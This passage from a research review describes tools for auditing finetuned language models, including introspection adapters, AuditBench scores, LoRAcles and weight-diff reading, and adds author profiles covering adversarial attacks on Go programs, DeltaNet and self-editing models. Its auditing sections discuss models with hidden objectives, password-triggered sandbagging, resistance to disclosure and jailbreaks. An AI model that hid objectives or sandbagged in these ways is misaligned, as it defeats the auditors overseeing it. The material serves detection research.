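The remaining change is a second training stage that uses direct preference optimization (DPO). After ordinary training on 90% of the behaviours, the researchers apply the adapter to models with the other 10% and collect its reports. A judge model scores each report from 1 to 10 against the true description. The researchers then form pairs of a good report y⁺, with a score of at least 7, and a worse report y⁻, at least two points lower. Some pairs set the true description against a description of an unrelated behaviour. In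 its standard form, DPO minimises

−log σ( β [ log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) ] ).

Here p is the probability of a report under the adapter in training, and p₀ is its probability under the adapter from the first stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls when the good report gains probability relative to the bad one. Unlike ordinary finetuning, which only rewards correct answers, this stage also shows the adapter its own plausible mistakes. It improved results on familiar and unfamiliar models.

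On AuditBench, an agent with the introspection adapter succeeded in 59% of attempts. Shenoy and colleagues reported 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. However, the revised version of AuditBench reports 58.0% for scaffolded text completion.

| Extra tool | Success on AuditBench | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Best white-box tool | 44% | Shenoy and colleagues |
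| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Introspection adapter | 59% | Shenoy and colleagues |

With 896 attempts per tool, chance alone gives each figure a standard error of more than 1.5 percentage points, so the two best tools are practically tied. An auditor might prefer the black-box tool because it doesn't require hundreds of specially made models. The adapter's result is still good evidence for the scaling hypothesis. DIT's adapters failed on each other's models, but this adapter gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, which another team had built by different methods and trained to resist disclosure.

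Shenoy and colleagues also tried their adapter on a replica of the Marks model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. When asked 100 general questions about its behaviour, the model reported 16 of its 52 reward-model biases with the adapter and two without it. One of the 16 was a bias it had picked up by generalising, not through direct training. But the model never stated that it was trying to score well with reward models, so the adapter failed at the original game's task, which was to find the hidden objective. The adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model, and its training did not teach it to identify a common cause of several. A human auditor who saw the 16 biases might guess their common cause, but nobody tested this.

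The sandbagging models from a UK AI Security Institute game were a harder case, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. Some claim of sandbagging appeared in 33.0% of the adapter's answers about two of these models, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which do not sandbag. The details were mostly wrong, and a typical answer described a model that failed questions about current events unless the user included a password, which was the pattern in the adapter's own training set. Shenoy and colleagues caution that the higher rate might reflect some incidental similarity between the sandbagging models and the models used to train the adapter, and they had no harmless Llama 70B models for comparison. The adapter also gave some warning of covert attacks on commercial finetuning services.

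### What improved with scale

Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the most important of their three changes. They trained adapters for three sizes of Qwen3 on the same categories of behaviour, without the preference stage, and tested them on new behaviours from those categories. The share of correct reports rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size, so size alone does not explain the rise.

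Training on more categories of behaviour helped less on unfamiliar models than on familiar ones. With Qwen3-14B, going from one category to seven raised the share of correct reports on new behaviours from the training categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the share rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. Llama 70B adapters trained on seven categories without a preference stage did much better on AuditBench, averaging 25.6% when the categories included benign roleplay and 40.5% when they did not. This comparison is loose because the models differ in more than size, but it agrees with the authors' view.

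In these percentages, a report counts as correct if it names the right kind of behaviour. For example, "I have issues with response length" counts as correct for a model that writes overlong answers. This standard is sensible if the aim is to give an investigator a lead, but it is less strict than requiring an accurate description.

The number of examples within each category seems to matter less. An adapter trained on 40% of the behaviours kept all of its AuditBench performance. This agrees with DIT's results and suggests that adding new kinds of behaviour helps more than adding further examples of old ones. The plateau shows that adding new kinds also has limits, at least for a 14-billion-parameter model.

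One cause of poor transfer may be memorisation. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an adapter trained in the original way quickly memorises its training models. Its training loss fell below 0.01 within 300 steps, and its performance on AuditBench peaked early and then slipped slightly. Their remedy is to create extra training models by averaging the weights of two existing ones,

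θ̃ = λθᵢ + (1 − λ)θⱼ,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Models finetuned from the same original can usually be averaged in this way, and the mixture shows something of both behaviours. The adapter then learns to produce a combined description. This costs no additional finetuning, and when three quarters of the training models were mixtures, the rate of correct reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points.

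Boëlle and colleagues also tested the method on models finetuned for ordinary language tasks, such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi. With rank-1 training and test models, the average grade for Gemma 3 1B rose from 3.95 to 4.24 out of 5. Such finetuning is more realistic than an invented persona, but each test task also appeared in training, with different data. The adapter therefore only had to recognise a familiar task in a new model, which is easier than describing an unfamiliar one. Mixing models makes better use of the behaviours researchers already have, but it cannot supply kinds of behaviour they lack.

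### False reports and existing knowledge

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapters have a high false-positive rate. When a model has none of the behaviours seen in training, the adapter tends to report one of them anyway. The problem is especially bad on the unmodified original model, where many of the reported behaviours come from the training set. This is a serious weakness for auditing, because most finetuned models presumably have no harmful hidden behaviour, and auditors would soon ignore a tool that flagged all of them.

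Training on more benign models, in the benign-roleplay category, lowered performance on AuditBench. The authors suspect that this category biases the adapter against predicting harmful behaviour. If so, part of the higher score without it comes from a bias towards predicting harm, which AuditBench cannot penalise because it has no harmless targets. Adding yes-or-no questions to the training gave a more promising result. The resulting adapter was right more than 90% of the time about whether a model had a named behaviour. An auditor could use such questions to check a suspicion, though the answers would first need testing on unmodified models.

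Very small adapters worked, which suggests that they bring out knowledge the finetuned model already has. In support of this, Shenoy and colleagues found signs of the behaviour in the model's intermediate layers with no adapter attached. Single-layer adapters work best around the middle of the network and become less effective when placed later. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the adapter switches the model into an "introspection mode", which has to happen early enough for later layers to act on it. They do not claim that this is introspection in a strict sense. The sandbagging reports show that the adapter does not only bring out existing knowledge, since it detected roughly the right sort of signal and then filled in details from its own training.

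Another experiment is relevant to the restriction in the Marks game. Goel and colleagues had wondered whether a scaled-up adapter could describe the original model. To test this, Shenoy and colleagues finetuned copies of each of two AuditBench models with other behaviours and trained an adapter to report only those behaviours. They then applied the adapter to the AuditBench model it started from. It reported the AuditBench behaviour in 8% of answers for one model and 10% for the other, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter was trained. Questioning the two models directly, without an adapter, had not revealed either behaviour.

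An auditor who has a suspect model's weights but not its original could do the same. Evidence from two behaviours suggests that the method would lose more than half of its sensitivity but still give some leads. These would be harder to tell apart from false reports, which are especially common when the adapter describes its own starting model.

### Reading the adapter's weights

*LoRAcles*, by De Schamphelaere, Bauer, Nanda and Ong, scales up in a different way, without inventing behaviours. It trains a language model, the LoRAcle, that takes the weights of a LoRA adapter as input and answers questions about them. The researchers first train many LoRAs, each on between 1 and 22 web documents, then train the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents. For example, one question asks for the topic of the training in a short phrase, and the answer is "Infrastructure repair and construction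 projects".

As with Activation Oracles, any text can supply training examples. The team trained on up to 100,000 LoRAs, and performance rose smoothly with the number of LoRAs, though they think the method may need refinement to scale further. The resulting models set a record on AuditBench even though they were trained on documents, not hidden behaviours. They can also describe some changes made by full-parameter finetuning and name some triggers.

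LoRAcles are prone to hallucination, which is also the main weakness of introspection adapters. They pick up only the most salient changes, so the authors consider them of limited use beyond narrow finetuning. AuditBench results for such tools are easy to overstate. An interim version, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, has a reported peak score of 48.2%, counting a success if any of six answers matched. According to its documentation, loose paraphrases of the true behaviours inflate scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. The 48.2% is therefore not comparable with the scores of investigating agents, which get ten predictions and follow a different procedure.

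It is unclear whether reading weights is better than running the finetuned model, as DIT does. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a related problem. Developers sometimes turn written instructions for an AI agent into a LoRA, and the paper tested ways to recover the instructions from it. The best method adds a second trained adapter to the finetuned model and has the combined model write out the instructions, which is essentially DIT with longer answers. It recovered 39% to 44% of the key instructions, against about 22% for the best method that only read weights. With the wrong LoRA attached, it recovered less than 2%, so the text did come from the LoRA. The weight-reading methods were trained on about 11,000 examples, far fewer than the largest LoRAcle was, so more data or a better design might close the gap.

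The same method almost completely failed on LoRAs trained to produce only answers shaped by the instructions, not the instructions themselves, recovering 1% to 2%. It had not been trained on any LoRAs of this sort, but a version trained on 45 of them still reached only about 7%. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* describes a similar split for a method that breaks weight diffs into their main directions, with strong results on AuditBench's document-trained models and near-baseline results on the transcript-trained ones. DIT's hidden-topic models also learned from answers alone, so such models can be read in principle. But a good score on models trained on descriptions of their own behaviour is weak evidence that a method will work on models trained without them.

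For LoRAs of this harder kind, Swadha and colleagues used an agent that runs the original and finetuned models side by side and looks for differences. They trained two models to follow an arbitrary rule in a text-based household game, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one. Agents that saw only the original model or expert demonstrations never found either rule. The rules appeared in over 80% of ordinary games, so these results are weak evidence about behaviours that appear only after a rare trigger. They do show that the original model is useful to an auditor, even one who doesn't examine either model's internals.

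## The authors' other research

Avichal Goel and Tony T. Wang contributed equally to the DIT paper, which they wrote with Yoon Kim and Nir Shavit. A Lightspeed grant and a compute grant from MIT AI Alignment, a student group, supported the project, and a Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship supported Wang.

Goel first described the method in his Master of Engineering thesis, which Kim supervised. He submitted it on 15 September 2025, three weeks before the first version of the paper came out. In the thesis, he asked whether natural language can describe an unknown diff at all, and tested the method in "two simple task settings". The paper has the larger goal of understanding weight diffs comprehensively. Its comparison with a GPT-5.1 agent must also be new, because OpenAI released that model two months after Goel submitted the thesis.

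### Wang's attacks on Go programs

An undated profile from the research nonprofit FAR.AI lists Tony Wang as a PhD student of Shavit's at MIT who is also affiliated with NIST, the US standards agency. He studies adversarial robustness, which is how well a system performs when someone is trying to make it fail.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo plays far better than any human, and it learned by playing against itself, which should have exposed any easily found weakness. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. The amount of search per move is measured in visits.

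The researchers looked for a weakness by having a new network, the adversary, play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. A program that plays itself can assume that its opponent chooses moves as it does, but the adversary could not, so Wang invented a different tree search that predicts the opponent's replies by querying KataGo's network. The adversary could query this network freely but had no access to its weights. Because an untrained network would lose almost every game, the adversary started against early, weak versions of KataGo. It moved on to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough, and later faced versions that searched more.

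The first adversary used 0.13% as much training compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against it when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained another adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it exposed a more serious flaw. This "cyclic" adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the corrected KataGo without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, where the researchers estimate KataGo is much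 stronger than the best human players. Against the original KataGo at ten million visits, it won 72% of 50 games. The sample is small, but the true rate is very probably above half.

The adversary plays Go poorly enough that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness, which people can learn to exploit too. Kellin Pelrine, a coauthor and Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

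KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. This stopped the existing adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, with Wang as one of three advisers, went on to test three defences:

- **More training on attack positions.** A new cyclic adversary beat KataGo's May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.
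- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defender could beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but the last attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary won 81% at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, though only 4% at 4,096.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The team trained a program with a vision transformer instead, and it lost 78% of games to a cyclic adversary at 65,536 visits.

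These defences increased the compute needed for an attack, and defending against any fixed attack took little compute. But none withstood an adversary trained after the defence was in place. Most of the reliable attacks were variants of the ring, which people can easily learn to avoid.

Wang and colleagues conclude that making a system more capable does not always make it robust enough, and that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving vehicles could have dire consequences. Tseng and colleagues add that if researchers can't make strongly superhuman programs robust in a game with fixed rules, they will probably find it even harder in open-ended applications. The Go results are strong evidence that a system can be superhuman on average and still fail badly, but weaker evidence about how common this is, since Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

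Wang also coauthored a 2024 study of the misuse of finetuning services, according to his dblp bibliography page, *Tony T. Wang 0001*. Another publication list, *Tony T. Wang*, includes a 2025 paper on failed attempts to find image jailbreaks (images that get a model to ignore its safety training) that transfer between models. Shenoy and colleagues thank him for his support during the program in which they developed introspection adapters.

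### Kim's work on efficient sequence models

Most language models are transformers, whose attention mechanism compares each token with all the tokens before it. The cost grows with the square of the text's length, and the model has to keep stored vectors for every earlier token. Linear attention replaces this growing store with a matrix S of fixed size. Each token t produces a key kₜ, a value vₜ and a query qₜ. The model writes to the matrix and reads an output oₜ from it as follows:

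Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ and oₜ = Sₜqₜ.

The weakness of this rule is that it only ever adds. If the same key of length 1 occurs first with value a and later with value b, a query for that key returns a + b. The delta rule corrects the stored value instead:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − βₜ(Sₜ₋₁kₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀ.

Here Sₜ₋₁kₜ is the value already stored under the key, and βₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each token. Multiplying both sides by a key of length 1 gives

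Sₜkₜ = (1 − βₜ)Sₜ₋₁kₜ + βₜvₜ,

so βₜ = 1 replaces the old value completely and βₜ = 0 leaves it alone. The update is also one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖Skₜ − vₜ‖².

Other researchers had already built a model on this rule, called DeltaNet, but their training method processed a text one token at a time, which wastes most of a modern chip's capacity. Kim was one of the authors who solved this problem. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (this is Bailin Wang, not Tony), showed that the matrix can be written as a sum of terms uᵢkᵢᵀ, where

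uₜ = βₜ(vₜ − Σᵢ uᵢ(kᵢ · kₜ)), summing over the earlier tokens i.

The corrections uₜ therefore depend only on vectors, and the training program does not need to store the whole matrix S after every token. It can split the text into chunks, typically of 64 or 128 tokens, process each chunk with fast matrix multiplications, and pass S only between chunks.

This made it practical to train a DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The table compares this model with a transformer and two other models that use a fixed-size memory.

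| Model | Perplexity | General tests | Facts from web pages | Facts from PDFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.85 | 50.9% | 66.6% | 27.4% |
| Mamba | 17.06 | 50.0% | 41.4% | 6.2% |
| Gated linear attention | 17.25 | 50.4% | 52.4% | 22.3% |
| DeltaNet | 16.87 | 51.6% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| DeltaNet with two attention layers | 16.55 | 51.8% | 71.0% | 29.8% |

*Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy.*

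DeltaNet matches the transformer at predicting text but is much worse at retrieving facts from the documents in the last two columns. Gated linear attention is also better than DeltaNet at this retrieval, which Yang and colleagues attribute to that model's larger memory. With ordinary attention restored in two layers, DeltaNet retrieves facts better than the transformer. At 3 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, pure DeltaNet averaged 59.8% on a set of standard tests, against 62.3% for a transformer trained in the same way. The results support combining the two mechanisms more than they support giving up attention.

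### Language models that write their own finetuning data

DeltaNet's memory matrix changes as the model reads, but its trained weights stay fixed. Kim also coauthored *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025), which describes SEAL, a method for having a model update its weights when it receives new information. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which in the main experiment is a list of the passage's implications. A training program then uses LoRA to finetune a copy of the model on the self-edit, and tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text.

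The researchers use an outer loop of reinforcement learning to improve the self-edits. For each passage, they sample several self-edits, keep the one that led to the best test result, and finetune the model to write more like it. They chose this simple procedure after finding two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms unstable.

They tested SEAL with Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, a set of passages with questions. The model learned either one passage at a time or 200 together.

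| Finetuning data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

*Share of questions answered correctly without seeing the passage.*

Finetuning on the passage alone barely helped the model answer questions. Adding implications that the model drew from the passage helped even before reinforcement learning, which then added 7.3 points for single passages and 2.8 points for 200. SEAL's lead over the much larger GPT-4.1 is negligible in the first column but more convincing in the second.

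In another experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters adapted to visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. Each self-edit specified training settings and ways of transforming the examples, such as rotating them. After reinforcement learning, 29 of 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before. The test had only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings. The result shows that the model learned to choose settings, but it doesn't show that the model became good at ARC in general.

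SEAL is slow to train because it tests each self-edit by finetuning and evaluating a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of the SQuAD training tested five self-edits for each of 50 passages, which would take two to three hours if run one at a time. Each passage also needs ready-made questions, though Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own. The model also gradually forgets earlier passages as it learns new ones. The researchers still expect methods like this to matter, because they think developers will run out of fresh human text and need models that can produce useful training data.

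Other researchers have since studied what a self-edit should contain. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit broadly as any executable procedure a system uses to modify itself to perform better. In principle, that could include collecting data or changing the software around the model. SEAL uses a much narrower form, in which the model fills in a fixed template. The follow-up looks for better strategies but still limits self-edits to training data and settings.

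### Shavit's theory of computation in superposition

Shavit studies superposition, in which a network uses more features than it has neurons. If only a few features are active at once, n neurons can represent a number of features that grows exponentially with n. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that n neurons can compute far fewer, at most on the order of n²/log n for a broad class of problems. In the simplest version of the argument, a network design that can carry out any of the m! reorderings of m features needs different parameters for each, which takes about m log m bits. A layer of n neurons has about n² parameters, so if each holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least on the order of m log m. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit. One of their techniques, which *Towards Combinatorial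 Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) calls feature channel coding, assigns the same set of neurons to two inputs that the network has to combine. Adler and others later found this technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), the gap between representing and computing features means that models probably face strong pressure to compress their computation into as few neurons as possible. The proofs cover simple logical functions, and it is unclear how closely they describe what large language models compute.
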